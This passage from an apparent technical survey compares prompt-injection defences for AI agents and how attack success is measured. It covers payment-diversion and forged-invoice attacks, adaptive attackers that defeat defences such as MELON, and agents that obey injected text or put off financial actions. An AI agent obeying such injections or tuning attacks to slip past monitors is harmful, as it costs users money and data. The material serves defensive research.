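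On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, MELON reduced the average success rate of four attacks from 16.1 to 0.24 per cent. Task completion without an attack fell from 80.4 to 68.0 per cent, and the number of model calls roughly doubled. MELON raised nine false alarms on the 97 tasks, all in cases where the user had told the agent to follow instructions in an outside source, such as a to-do list on a website. Zhu and colleagues argue that these cases are real security risks, though the user had authorised the agent to depend on the outside text.

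MELON's results also depended on how it did the re-run and compared the outputs. The strongest of the four attacks succeeded in 0.95 per cent of attempts when MELON replaced the request with the neutral task, and in 2.7 per cent when it deleted the request. The rate was 17.3 per cent when MELON compared the agent's complete output instead of just its tool calls, because the wording of the two runs differed even when they made the same harmful call.

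MELON looks only at tool calls, so it can miss attacks that work through the text of a reply. Of 66 attacks that it missed across three models, 73 per cent worked this way, for example by persuading the user to buy something expensive. MELON also detects partial injections poorly. If an injection makes an agent send $102 instead of $100, the transfer still depends on the user's request, so it should not appear in the run without that request.

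### Weakening the text

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, keep both the request and the tool results but try to remove the results' power to give orders. They start from an ideal version of the tool results that provides the same facts and no steering. Let p(c) be the probability that the agent makes tool call c after reading the real results, and p₀(c) the probability after reading the ideal version. The control effect on the call is

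log p(c) − log p₀(c).

Control potency measures steering over all possible calls. It is the relative entropy between the two distributions of tool calls:

Σ P(c) log [P(c) / P₀(c)],

where each c is now the complete set of calls the agent makes in one step. If the agent makes one call per step, control potency is the average control effect. For example, suppose an injection raises the probability of paying Mallory from 0.01 to 0.95 and lowers that of paying Alice from 0.99 to 0.05. The control effects are 6.6 and −4.3 bits, and the potency is 6.0 bits. There are only two payees, so the choice itself can't carry more than 1 bit. Like the belief-based measures, control potency reflects how surprising the agent's behaviour would be to someone who expected no steering.

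AttriGuard computes neither quantity, because the ideal version doesn't exist and many companies don't reveal their models' probabilities. Nor could a defender construct the ideal version separately for each call by deleting whatever had prompted it, since finding that text is the purpose of the measurement. AttriGuard instead rewrites every tool result in the same way, without looking at the call:

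1. It turns code-like structures into plain sentences.
2. It changes commands and remarks addressed to "you" into third-person descriptions of what the text states.
3. In the strictest setting, it also removes claims that one action is necessary for another.

The agent's model then chooses its next action again, with its past actions unchanged and the rewritten results in place of the originals. Keeping the past actions fixed prevents small differences in planning from accumulating until the two runs have little in common.

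AttriGuard allows a proposed call if the second run contains the same call with the same arguments. If the second run calls the same function with different arguments, a language model checks whether the proposed call is still consistent with the user's task. If the second run doesn't call that function, AttriGuard blocks the proposed call and tells the agent to continue with the user's task.

He and colleagues tested AttriGuard on AgentDojo after removing 62 of the 944 attack cases, which they considered out of scope. The removed cases were attacks that involved only text, and tasks in which the user had let an outside document decide the action the attacker wanted. The table includes CaMeL, which commits the agent to a plan before it reads anything untrusted. The attack figures are averages over four templates, and the times come from runs under one of them.

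| Model | Defence | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks succeeding | Seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | none | 57.6% | 16.9% | 11 |
| | MELON | 54.4% | 0.3% | 17 |
| | CaMeL | 38.0% | 0% | 165 |
| | AttriGuard | 67.4% | 0% | 32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | none | 59.8% | 15.5% | 14 |
| | MELON | 54.4% | 10.5% | 29 |
| | CaMeL | 37.0% | 0% | 105 |
| | AttriGuard | 54.4% | 0% | 41 |

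AttriGuard matches CaMeL's security on these attacks and completes far more tasks. On Gemini, it completes nine more of the 92 tasks than the agent does with no defence. That gain may have little to do with blocking attacks, because AttriGuard also instructs the agent to make independent calls together. Zhu and colleagues had earlier found that only 1.3 per cent of attacks succeeded against MELON on the same Llama model, with a partly different set of templates, so these rates depend heavily on the attacks chosen.

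The strength of the rewriting affects the results as well. The next table shows GPT-4.1-mini under a single attack template:

| What AttriGuard does | Tasks completed, no attack | Attacks succeeding |
|---|---|---|
| rewrites code-like structures only | 76.5% | 12.2% |
| also rewrites commands (default) | 70.6% | 0% |
| also removes claims of necessity | 67.7% | 0% |
| lets the agent act on the default rewritten text, with no second run | 61.8% | 0% |

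Whether an injection passes the test can therefore depend on how much steering the rewriting removes. AttriGuard uses the rewritten text only for checking because rewriting loses details that the agent needs for its task, as the last row shows.

AttriGuard did much worse on a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench, where the same attack template still succeeded in 38.5 per cent of runs with GPT-4.1-mini, down from 94.3 per cent. He et al. attribute this mainly to the scoring, which counts any use of certain sensitive tools as a successful attack, even when the user's request calls for it.

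### When two documents carry the same injection

Suppose two documents contain the same order to pay Mallory. The agent pays her with probability 0.95 if it reads either or both, and 0.01 if it reads neither. Removing the first document leaves the second, so the probability stays at 0.95 and the first document scores 0. The second scores 0 for the same reason, although together they raise the probability by 0.94.

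*TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) describes a case with two texts, only one of which is malicious. The malicious text orders the model to give a certain release date for a television series. The other is an honest announcement of the same date, and removing either text changes the output little.

Giving the model one document at a time avoids this problem but misses attacks that need more than one document. If an attacker splits an instruction between two documents so that neither works alone, each scores 0 by itself, even though removing either one would stop the attack.

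Shapley values, from cooperative game theory, cover both situations. A document's Shapley value is how much the probability rises, on average, when that document is added to the context, taken over all possible orders of adding the documents one by one. With two duplicates, whichever comes first adds 0.94 and the other adds nothing, so each averages 0.47.

| Attack | Remove one | Use one alone | Shapley value of each | Remove both |
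|---|---|---|---|---|
| same order in both documents | 0 | 0.94 | 0.47 | 0.94 |
| order split between them | 0.94 | 0 | 0.47 | 0.94 |

Shapley values always add up to the total effect, here 0.94, but they can't distinguish the two attacks. Each copy's value also shrinks as more copies are added. With ten copies of the order, each would get 0.094, so a threshold on individual documents might miss them all.

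The duplicates would cause problems for CausalArmor. Removing either tool result alone changes nothing, and if the injection has fully taken over the agent, removing the user's request changes nothing either. At the default setting, the test then compares zero with zero, and small fluctuations decide the outcome. Kim and colleagues argue that attacks spread over several tool results usually still depend on one decisive passage, and they leave tests on groups of results to future work. AttriGuard and MELON avoid the problem by treating all the tool results together, but this also means they can't show which document was responsible.

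Finding the responsible documents takes more runs. For 20 documents, the totals including the original run are:

| Method | Runs of the model |
|---|---|
| alter all documents together | 2 |
| remove each document in turn | 21 |
| also remove every pair | 211 |
| estimate Shapley values from 50 random orders | about 950 |
| calculate Shapley values exactly | 1,048,576 |

Removing texts in pairs is enough when there are two copies of a text, but not when there are three. TracLLM reduces the computation by scoring groups of texts. To find the five most influential of 200 texts, it divides them into ten groups of 20, keeps the five groups with the highest scores, splits each in half and repeats until every group holds a single text.

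TracLLM can also average only the largest 20 per cent of the rises in probability, because most of the others carry little information. This helps with duplicated text, because with up to five copies, each is added first in at least a fifth of the orders and so would score the full 0.94. The scores then no longer add up to the total effect. This matters little for finding the text responsible, but it means the scores can't measure how much influence there was.

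### Tracing an answer through a long document

ContextCite, an earlier method, deletes about half the sentences at random, records the probability of the original answer, and repeats this 32 times or more. It then fits a linear formula that uses which sentences were present to predict the log-odds of the answer. Each sentence's weight in the formula is its score. An answer usually depends on only a few sentences, so most weights are close to zero and 32 runs can be enough for a text of 98 sentences.

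Cohen-Wang and colleagues suspected that the linear formula would fail when many sentences repeat the same information. In the duplicate example, an exact linear fit gives each of two copies half of the total change in log-odds. With ten copies, each gets only 1/512 of it, because removing one matters only when the other nine are already gone. The chance that any of 32 random deletions removes all ten is about 3 per cent, so the method would probably detect no effect.

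Cohen-Wang and colleagues also tested ContextCite on successful prompt injections. It ranked the injected sentence first in 90 per cent of handwritten attacks and 85 per cent of computer-optimised attacks on the small model Phi-3-mini, and in about 99 per cent of another type of optimised attack on Llama 3 8B. The first two sets contained only about 20 examples each.

One of the misses was a partial injection. A user asked what a Japanese pool player was famous for, and the article contained an injected instruction to mention 10-ball, a variant of pool. The model's answer was mostly accurate but included a false reference to 10-ball, and the injected sentence ranked among the top three sources but not first. The rest of the answer came from the article's genuine sentences, so they scored highly too. ContextCite can also score a chosen phrase, and choosing only "10-ball" might have put the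 injection first, but that requires knowing which words are wrong.

Later work returned to attention weights to save time. In *AttnTrace*, Wang, Geng and colleagues (2025) found that duplicates also affect attention, because the model spreads it over all the texts that could have produced the answer. Their method measures attention on random subsets of the context, where competing texts are less likely to appear together, and averages the weights of only the most attended tokens in each text. On questions from the HotpotQA dataset, 95 per cent of the texts it identified were malicious, compared with 80 per cent for TracLLM. It took about 10 seconds per question, while TracLLM took over 100. The method is useful for investigating an attack afterwards, but its scores are attention weights, which don't estimate how the answer would change without the text.

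### Noise and substitute models

When a provider doesn't reveal probabilities, a tester has to estimate them by running the agent repeatedly. A single re-run is enough to expose a complete takeover, but detecting a small shift takes many runs. In the earlier example, a different greeting changed the probability from 0.97 to 0.96. A tester would need roughly 2,600 runs of each version before that difference exceeded the usual margin of error.

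Single re-runs also cause false alarms that accumulate over a task. If each legitimate call has a 99 per cent chance of passing AttriGuard's test, a task with 18 calls has a 17 per cent chance of losing at least one. AgentDojo's travel tasks need up to 18 calls, and Llama 3.3 70B completed about 20 per cent fewer of them with AttriGuard. To make results repeatable, He and colleagues turned off random sampling and fixed the random seeds where they could, but results still varied occasionally. They attributed this mainly to providers sending requests to different servers or model versions.

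CausalArmor needs probabilities that Google and Anthropic do not generally provide, so it calculates support with a smaller open model, Gemma 3 12B. The scores therefore describe how the text affects Gemma, not the agent. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024) found in *AttriBoT* that smaller substitutes reproduce a model's leave-one-out scores less faithfully. In Kim and colleagues' tests with Gemini 3 Pro as the agent, substitutes with more than 8 billion parameters caught most attacks, and those with more than 12 billion caught nearly all. These results support using a substitute to detect blatant attacks, but they don't show that the scores are accurate.

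All of these methods can also miss influence that comes through text the agent has already written. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a model that writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old." Removing the source of the birth year hardly affects the second sentence, because the first is still there. AttriGuard has the same weakness when it keeps the agent's past actions and reasoning fixed, since an injection may have shaped them several steps earlier. Only replaying the whole trajectory would remove that influence.

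### Attackers who know the test

He et al. gave an automated attacker a description of each defence and feedback from its decisions, and allowed it up to 200 attempts on each of 61 AgentDojo cases. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, the attack success rate rose from 0 to 82 per cent against MELON, from 0 to 30 per cent against PromptArmor, and from 0 to 6.6 per cent against AttriGuard in its strictest setting (9.8 per cent on Llama 3.3 70B). With 500 attempts, the rate reached 90 per cent against MELON but stayed the same against AttriGuard. The 6.6 per cent figure represents only four of the 61 cases, so the true rate could plausibly be between 3 and 16 per cent.

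Kim and colleagues do not report an equivalent test of CausalArmor, with attacks tuned to lower its support scores, although the attacker in DoomArena does adapt to the conversation. They warn that someone who knew which substitute model the defence used could tune an attack against it offline, and they advise operators to keep the model secret or change it regularly. These measures offer no protection under the usual assumption that the attacker knows the defence.

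The attacks that defeated AttriGuard all tried to make the agent visit a particular website, which could pass for a reasonable step in the user's task. A mild suggestion was enough to make the agent do this, so it still made the call after AttriGuard had weakened the text. More attempts didn't help the attacker with other goals. The remaining weakness therefore seems to come less from the rewriting than from the user's request, which left room for the agent to visit websites the user had never mentioned.

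## Why do legitimate documents look like attacks?

If Alice's account number has 12 digits, looking it up takes about 40 bits of influence, while a false note that she no longer needs the money has at most 1 bit. Counting bits therefore gives the authorised lookup a higher score than the attack.

CausalArmor compares how strongly the user's request and each tool result support an action. Ahad and colleagues tested whether that comparison separates legitimate lookups from attacks.

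### Moving one value from the request to a tool

The comparison uses 24 constructed cases, six for each of four actions: sending money, sending an email, adding someone to Slack and adding a participant to a calendar event. In one version of each case, the user's request contains a value that the action needs, such as Alice's account number. In another, a legitimate tool returns the same value. The user's permission, the action and its effect stay the same, and there is no attacker.

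Another version keeps the same function but changes what the user chose, for example by paying Mallory instead of Alice. The experimenters supplied this action themselves and had the models score it, so the comparison tests the score, not how often an agent would obey an attacker.

The score is how much the request supports the action minus how much the untrusted text supports it, so an action with a lower score looks more like an attack. One full set of scores uses probabilities from Llama 3.3 70B, and another uses probabilities from Gemma 3 12B.

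| | Llama | Gemma |
|---|---|---|
| Mean change when the value moves from request to tool | −1.18 | −1.01 |
| Cases where this move looked more like an attack | 24 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Mean change when the action becomes unauthorised | −0.53 | −0.46 |
| Cases where the unauthorised action looked more like an attack | 17 of 24 | 23 of 24 |
| Cases where the harmless move changed the score more | 23 of 24 | 14 of 24 |

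Attacks did change the score, but the harmless move changed it about twice as much on average. With Gemma, though, the harmless move had the larger effect in only a little over half the cases.

The score measured influence correctly, but it is a mistake to read a shift in influence from the request to the tool as a sign of attack. When the value moved from the request to the tool's output, support from the request fell and support from the tool rose in all 24 cases. The moved value accounted for 99.7 per cent of the shift under Llama and 96.4 per cent under Gemma.

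### From scores to decisions

At CausalArmor's default threshold, moving the value changed the verdict in 20 of the 24 cases under Llama and 18 under Gemma, always from "allow" to "flag". Changing the threshold doesn't solve the problem. Ahad and colleagues tried every threshold that would change a verdict, and those that flagged no harmless case caught only 12 of 48 unauthorised actions under Llama and 18 under Gemma. The default caught 36 under Llama and 44 under Gemma, but also flagged 30 and 35 of the 48 matching authorised actions.

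AgentWatcher, another defence, finds the most influential text and has a language model judge it against written rules. When the outside text agreed with the user, AgentWatcher flagged 21 of 24 unauthorised actions and only 4 of 24 authorised ones. When the text contradicted the user, it flagged all 24 actions of each kind, including those that still did exactly what the user had asked. In a separate test on 200 inputs, AgentWatcher cut attack success from 16 per cent to zero but also reduced task completion from 60 to 28 per cent.

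AttriGuard failed differently. The next table shows what happened to 240 authorised and 240 unauthorised calls in its second run, which used weakened tool results, and in its later review.

| | Authorised calls | Unauthorised calls |
|---|---|---|
| Allowed at once because the second run matched | 70 | 138 |
| Sent to review | 169 | 101 |
| Blocked by the review | 112 | 86 |
| Blocked in total | 113 | 87 |

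The review blocked 85 per cent of the unauthorised calls that reached it and 66 per cent of the authorised ones. But more than half of the unauthorised calls never reached it, because the second run had produced the same call. The data don't show whether the attacker's text caused this. The confidence interval for the difference in total blocking runs from 36 percentage points fewer unauthorised calls blocked to 15 points more, so the test doesn't show that AttriGuard blocks either kind more often.

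### What happened when the agent kept going

These results suggest that AttriGuard would block many legitimate actions, especially when a document contradicts the user. Ahad and colleagues predicted this before running complete agents on 14 benchmark tasks, but the prediction was wrong. Each cell in the next table is out of 70 runs.

| Outside text | Unauthorised outcome, AttriGuard off | Unauthorised outcome, on | Authorised outcome, off | Authorised outcome, on |
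|---|---|---|---|---|
| none added | 0 | 0 | 41 | 35 |
| agrees with the user | 0 | 0 | 60 | 52 |
| contradicts the user | 17 | 2 | 38 | 47 |

AttriGuard prevented most of the unauthorised outcomes. It also seems to have helped the agent do what the user wanted when the text was hostile, although the rise from 38 to 47 is within the margin of error. In the harmless conditions, the agent did what the user wanted in six and eight fewer runs with AttriGuard, but 14 tasks are too few to say much about these losses.

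A defence can reduce attacks substantially even if its signal is a poor guide to what the user permitted, because the agent can still do the authorised task after an attack is blocked. With contradictory text, AttriGuard blocked 13 unauthorised proposals, and in 12 of those runs the agent went on to do what the user had authorised. It also blocked nine authorised proposals, and the agent recovered from none of those blocks.

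### How much the audit proves

The audit provides strong evidence about the score but little evidence of how often the problem arises, because its 24 cases were constructed. A smaller sample of ordinary benchmark runs suggests the problem isn't rare. Among 29 consequential decisions, the request provided most of the support in 75 per cent of cases where the user had supplied the needed value, but in only 17 per cent of cases where the agent had to find it.

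The CausalArmor results also come from a reconstruction, because the original code was not available. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the reconstruction completed 51.5 per cent of tasks when there was no attack, fairly close to the 56.3 per cent that Kim and colleagues reported. It let 3.4 per cent of attacks succeed, more than the original did. In a check, it started its cleaning step on 18 of 26 harmless decisions. That step took about 2.4 seconds on average, but needless cleaning does not necessarily make the task fail.

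AttriGuard tries to address part of the objection by rewriting a text to keep its information and remove only its control. He et al. give the example of a user who tells an agent to read a web page and email Alice if it is in English, or Bob if it is not. The page has 1 bit of authorised influence over the recipient. An attacker who wants the email to go to Carol must influence the agent beyond that bit, and AttriGuard is designed to catch the excess. The live study gives this design some support, but 138 unauthorised calls matched the second run, so the rewriting does not fully separate information from control.

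Ordinary benchmarks rarely test whether a measure can handle details that the user has left to a document. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after reading something. Third-party instructions that help with the task, such as a checkout page's request to log in first, are also rare. An influence score can look accurate on these benchmarks because strong influence from a document usually does mean an attack there.

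However, this imbalance has mostly made defences look better than they are. All 60 tasks in AgentDyn require replanning and include a helpful outside instruction. An undefended GPT-4o agent completed 53 per cent of them when there was no attack. With CaMeL, which commits to a plan in advance, it completed none. With DRIFT, which starts from a plan but can revise it, it completed 30 per cent, and with PIGuard, a detector of injected instructions, 10 per cent. Repeating the user's request after every tool result gave a completion rate of 63 per cent, but 31 per cent of attacks still succeeded, compared with 38 per cent for the undefended agent. AgentDyn did not test CausalArmor, AttriGuard or MELON, so its results don't show how influence measures would perform.

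### Tracing an action to evidence the user asked for

*ARGUS* (Weng, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes a defence for requests such as "pay my latest electricity bill", which the agent can't carry out without relying on the bill. An attacker might add a note to the bill asking for a second payment of the same amount, to another account, as a service charge. Both payments use the same tool and depend on the bill.

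ARGUS asks whether legitimate evidence is enough to justify each action:

1. It derives three limits from the user's request, covering what kind of task it is and how far it extends.
2. It divides each new document into passages and labels each one as legitimate or anomalous, checking doubtful claims against what the agent read earlier.
3. When the agent proposes an action that changes something, ARGUS traces every argument back to the passages that support it.
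4. If any support is anomalous, it checks whether the legitimate passages would justify the action by themselves.
5. It releases the action only if the evidence is sufficient and the action stays within the limits from step 1.

The bill can therefore determine the amount without authorizing a second payment. Weng and colleagues call this conditional authority. Their benchmark, AgentLure, combines 40 tasks of this kind with eight types of attack, for 320 attacked cases. The agent and the defence both ran on GPT-4o-mini.

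| Defence | Attacks succeeding | Tasks completed, no attack | Tasks completed, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 28.8% | 92.5% | 38.4% |
| fixed list of tools chosen from the request | 8.8% | 65.0% | 35.3% |
| DRIFT | 8.1% | 80.0% | 35.0% |
| MELON | 1.6% | 65.0% | 10.9% |
| ARGUS | 3.8% | 87.5% | 34.1% |

MELON stopped more attacks, but it also stopped the agent from completing many legitimate tasks. ARGUS came much closer to preserving normal work. Under attack, though, the agent completed only about a third of its tasks, slightly fewer than with no defence, so blocking a wrong payment often didn't lead the agent to make the right one.

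Most of the protection comes from labelling the passages. Attack success rose from 3.8 to 25.0 per cent when Weng and colleagues treated every document as a single legitimate passage, but only to 8.1 per cent when they checked actions against the original request instead of the derived limits. Measuring influence is therefore useful mainly after the acceptable influences have been identified in a separate step.

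That judgement is hard to make reliably. In an adaptive test, people used their knowledge of how ARGUS worked to rewrite the attacks, and the attacks' success rate rose to 5.9 per cent. The test was mild because each final rewrite got only one attempt.

Zhang, Bertran and colleagues (2026) tested ARGUS independently in *Beyond Instruction Override* and got less favourable results. Their attacks tamper with a task instead of replacing it. In one case, a user asks an agent to settle a dispute over a damaged item and names the order record as the basis for the refund. The record allows $899.99, but the buyer's evidence claims that $1,074.99 is due. Across five models, ARGUS reduced the success rate of such attacks from 17.0 to 9.8 per cent, but it also reduced the completion rate of unattacked tasks from 95.3 to 78.9 per cent. False statements about the current state of affairs, such as a wrong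 "authorised total", read like the ordinary evidence that the agent is supposed to use, and they succeeded against ARGUS more often than direct demands did (12.3 against 8.1 per cent).

### When a defence discards the document's content

Many defences suppress any text that resembles an instruction, an error similar to treating necessary information as an attack. Honest documents often contain instructions, and some tasks require the agent to preserve them. If a product review tells readers to ignore all other reviews, a translator should translate that sentence, while a summariser should not obey it.

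An attack success rate doesn't distinguish a model that translates an embedded instruction from one that drops it. *Security-Fidelity Tradeoffs* (Hermon, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) introduces SecFid, a benchmark that separates these outcomes. In one task, the model must list every university named in a text that contains the inserted question "What state is Stanford University in?" A model that answers the question outputs "California", one that treats it as data includes Stanford in the list, and one that ignores it leaves Stanford out.

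The benchmark has 1,168 examples, divided among counting, extraction, translation and editing. Security is the share of outputs that do not obey the inserted text, and fidelity is the share that do not ignore it. None of the 48 combinations of model, defence and reasoning setting scored highly on both. Llama 3.3 70B had the highest fidelity, 96.5 per cent, but only 47.8 per cent security. The most secure configurations scored 99.3 per cent on security and between 71.0 and 73.9 per cent on fidelity.

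The next table breaks down some of these scores by how the outputs handled the inserted text. SecAlign trains a model to prefer the trusted instruction over an injected one, while DefensiveTokens adds specially trained tokens to the prompt. Rows can add up to more than 100 per cent because an output can both obey the inserted text and process it.

| Model | Defence | Obeyed | Ignored | Processed as data |
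|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | none | 49.1% | 7.7% | 50.2% |
| | DefensiveTokens | 1.9% | 53.7% | 37.7% |
| | SecAlign | 0.7% | 26.1% | 67.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | none | 52.2% | 3.5% | 57.1% |
| | SecAlign | 0.7% | 29.0% | 70.1% |

On Llama 3.1 8B, the two defences are almost equally secure, but DefensiveTokens makes the model drop the inserted text twice as often as SecAlign does. Among the examples where the undefended model had obeyed the inserted text, the model with SecAlign processed the text correctly in 54 per cent and omitted it in 37 per cent, compared with 27 per cent and 60 per cent with DefensiveTokens.

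The table also shows that the fidelity score overstates how well undefended models process the text. An output that only obeys the injection counts as faithful because it hasn't ignored the text. SecAlign lowers the fidelity of Llama 3.3 70B by 25.5 points, but the model processes the text correctly more often with SecAlign than without it. Omissions do rise from 3.5 to 29.0 per cent, but the trade-off is less severe than the two headline scores suggest.

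Further training can change this trade-off. Hermon and colleagues trained the smaller SecAlign model further, rewarding it most for processing the text, less for ignoring it and least for obeying it. On editing, which they had left out of this training, correct processing rose from 43.2 to 80.6 per cent while obedience stayed below 1 per cent. But they fixed their attacks in advance, so the result doesn't show that the gain would hold against an attacker who adapts.

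The same loss appears in agents. In 252 scenarios with the inserted text in a tool result, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5.4 never called the attacker's tool. Their fidelity ranged from 53.2 to 72.6 per cent, so they omitted a good deal of content despite perfect security scores. SecAlign on Llama 3.3 70B reached 98.0 per cent security but only 31.7 per cent fidelity.

How much loss is acceptable depends on the costs. Let α be the probability that a suspicious passage is an attack, C_sec the cost of obeying an attack and C_fid the cost of dropping honest text. Keeping the passage has an expected cost of α C_sec, and removing it has an expected cost of (1 − α) C_fid. Removal is therefore cheaper when

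α > C_fid / (C_fid + C_sec).

If an attack would cost $99 and losing a legitimate sentence would cost $1, the agent should remove any text with more than a 1 per cent chance of being malicious. If the costs were reversed, it should remove only text with more than a 99 per cent chance. But this chance, α, has to be the probability that the text would make the agent do something the user didn't authorise, and a measure of influence doesn't provide that probability.

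### What has to come from outside the measurement

Return to the page that decides between Alice and Bob, and imagine a faulty agent that emails Bob about every page that isn't in English, whatever the user asked. One user requests exactly that rule. Another says to email Alice in every case, and an attacker who knows about the fault writes the page in French to divert the message. Call the two requests t₁ and t₂. The agent behaves identically under both:

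P(y | t₁, u) = P(y | t₂, u) for every output y and every page u.

Channel capacity is 1 bit for both requests, and contamination is equal if the pages arrive equally often. Removing or rewording the page changes the agent's behaviour by the same amount in both cases. Deleting the request also leaves the two cases equal, because the same page remains. Any score calculated from this behaviour must therefore be the same for both, although the page's influence is authorised in only one.

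The request must therefore serve both as the agent's input and as the standard for judging what the agent did. AttriGuard gets this standard indirectly, by having the agent read the request again without the attacker's pressure. If the agent is competent, its choice in this second run shows how it interprets the request. The faulty agent would repeat its fault in the second run.

Some signals inside a model may also reflect the standard. *CounterSteer* (2026), which steers a model away from an internal pattern associated with obeying injections, found that this pattern is weak or absent when the legitimate context tells the model to follow a document's instructions. A control test indicated that the pattern tracks permission rather than the mere mention of instructions. This doesn't contradict the argument above, because the permission is part of the model's input. But a probe could recover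 information about authority that the amount of influence doesn't capture.

A model's own reading of the request can be unreliable. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) gave an assistant the same emails with a request that either asked only for a summary or authorised replies. Llama 3.3 70B replied in over 97 per cent of cases when it had permission, as it should, but also in about half of the cases when it did not. After SecAlign training, it replied in more than 85 per cent of the cases without permission.

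It is safer to keep the permissions separately. *Conflux* (2026) records which people influenced an action, then checks with an access-control system whether that combination is allowed. In one of its examples, an agent may act on Ava's information, or on Ava's and Ben's together, but not on Ben's alone. Adding a source of influence can make a forbidden action permitted, which a rule that only limits total influence could not express.

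Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian give a short proof that high error rates are unavoidable when the information that separates a legitimate case from an attack is missing. Suppose the two cases look identical to a decision-maker that allows the action with probability p. It then permits the attack with probability p and blocks the legitimate action with probability 1 − p. These error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50 per cent or more. The proof is for agents that receive claims they can't verify, but the same arithmetic applies to a check based only on an influence score.

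Knowing the user's request is enough to resolve the refund dispute. If the user named the order record as the basis for the amount, the buyer's figure has no authority. If the user asked only why the buyer wants a refund, the agent should report the buyer's claim, even if it is false. Zhang and colleagues therefore define an injection as an attempt to influence a decision over which its source has no authority. If the source does have authority over the subject, they treat a false claim as misinformation.

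The user's request does not always distinguish a legitimate document from an attack. One attack that defeated ARGUS used a forged invoice, which made the attacker's account the only one the agent could find. A genuine invoice with the same wording would have had the same influence, and the user would have authorised the agent to rely on it. Only evidence from outside the invoice, such as a digital signature or the supplier's confirmation, could distinguish the two.

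## What does an attack success rate measure?

An attack success rate (ASR) measures how often an attack causes a specific outcome that the user did not authorise, such as a payment to Mallory. The tester must first choose that outcome, which requires a judgement that counting bits does not. Most of the experiments described so far report a rate of this kind.

### How AgentDojo scores a run

The usual scheme comes from *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which pairs user tasks with attacker goals from the same simulated setting. In one banking pair, the user asks the agent to pay a bill, and the attacker wants it to send as much money as possible to another account. The first version has 629 pairs. After each run, short programs inspect the simulated bank or mailbox to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. *AgentDojo*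 does not use a language model as the judge, because an injection that fools the agent might also fool the judge.

They report three figures:

- Benign utility is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when nobody is attacking.
- Utility under attack is the share of pairs in which the agent completes the user's task without harmful side effects.
- Targeted ASR is the share of pairs in which the agent carries out the attacker's goal.

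An agent can also fail at both tasks, for example because a defence stopped the run, so a low ASR doesn't imply high utility under attack.

### A difference between two probabilities

Let E be the event that the attacker's goal is met, u a document with an injection, and u′ a harmless document with the same facts. For one pair, ASR estimates P(E | t, u). Part of this may have nothing to do with the attack, as in Agent Security Bench, where an agent can trigger a "success" by using a tool that the user's own request calls for. Subtracting the rate on the harmless document removes that part:

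P(E | t, u) − P(E | t, u′).

If Mallory gets paid in 95 per cent of attacked runs and 1 per cent of harmless ones, the corrected rate is 94 percentage points. Under noninterference, the corrected rate would be zero for every event, so it measures integrity, but only for the one event being counted.

The total variation distance looks at all of them. It is the largest difference in probability over every possible set A of outputs:

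For a fixed trusted input t and untrusted input u, an attack success rate estimates P(A | t, u), the probability that the model's output falls in the set A of outputs that count as a successful attack. Replacing u with another untrusted input u′ can change this probability by at most the total variation distance (TV) between the two output distributions, which is the largest change over all possible sets A. It equals half the sum of the absolute changes in probability over individual outputs y: TV = max over A of |P(A | t, u) − P(A | t, u′)| = ½ Σ |P(y | t, u) − P(y | t, u′)|.

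Since E is one of those sets, the corrected ASR can never exceed the total variation distance. It is therefore a lower bound on how much the injection changed the agent's behaviour. (Cryptographers define security through an attacker's advantage, often a difference of this kind, and Villa, Kohno and colleagues (2026), in *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI*, extend that approach to AI systems.)

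The bound can be loose. Suppose a tool result tries to divert Alice's $100 to Mallory, with these invented probabilities:

| What the agent does | Harmless result | Result with injection |
|---|---|---|
| pays Alice $100 | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| pays Alice $102 | 0 | 0.30 |
| pays Mallory | 0 | 0.10 |
| pays nobody | 0.03 | 0.20 |

The corrected ASR is 0.10, but the total variation distance is 0.57. Like the corrected ASR, the fall in task completion from 0.97 to 0.40 is a difference in the probability of one event, so it is also a lower bound on the distance. Here it equals the distance, because the correct payment is the only outcome that became less likely.

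Total variation distance alone would be a poor way to detect attacks. If two legitimate banking tools returned different account numbers for Alice, the distance between the model's output distributions would be close to 1, even though no attack had occurred. An attack success rate avoids this problem because it counts only a bad event specified in advance.

AgentDojo's attack success rate does not subtract a baseline, meaning how often the agent does what the attacker wants without an attack. This makes little difference for a goal such as sending money to a stranger, which an agent almost never does unprompted. It matters more when the attacker's goal looks like an ordinary mistake, which the agent might make anyway.

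### Low rates without resistance

An agent may fail to meet an attacker's goal because it isn't capable enough. Debenedetti and colleagues found that more capable models tended to be easier to attack, and suggest that weaker ones often fail to carry out the goal even when the injection has worked. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes an AgentDojo feature that can test whether an agent is able to achieve the attacker's goal by giving it that goal as an ordinary user request. If an agent achieved a goal in 60 per cent of runs when the user asked for it and 30 per cent when an attacker did, the ASR would understate how often it obeyed the attacker.

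Caution, like incompetence, can lower an agent's attack success rate (ASR) even when the agent isn't resisting the attack. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of zero on AgentDojo with the default prompt. In the run records, it often put off financial actions when the details were incomplete. The experimenters therefore switched to a prompt telling the agent it had enough information to act, so that they would not mistake inaction for resistance.

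An ASR also depends on what counts as success. One of the attack goals in AgentDojo's travel tasks is to make the agent book the most expensive hotel in Paris and email the user's personal information to the attacker. GPT-4o's ASR on this goal was 0 per cent, but Debenedetti and colleagues found that the agent often did one of the two, so the user would still lose money or data. A second test in *Render Before Reading* is more lenient and counts a success as soon as the agent calls the attacker's chosen tool.

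### Attacks that stay close to the task

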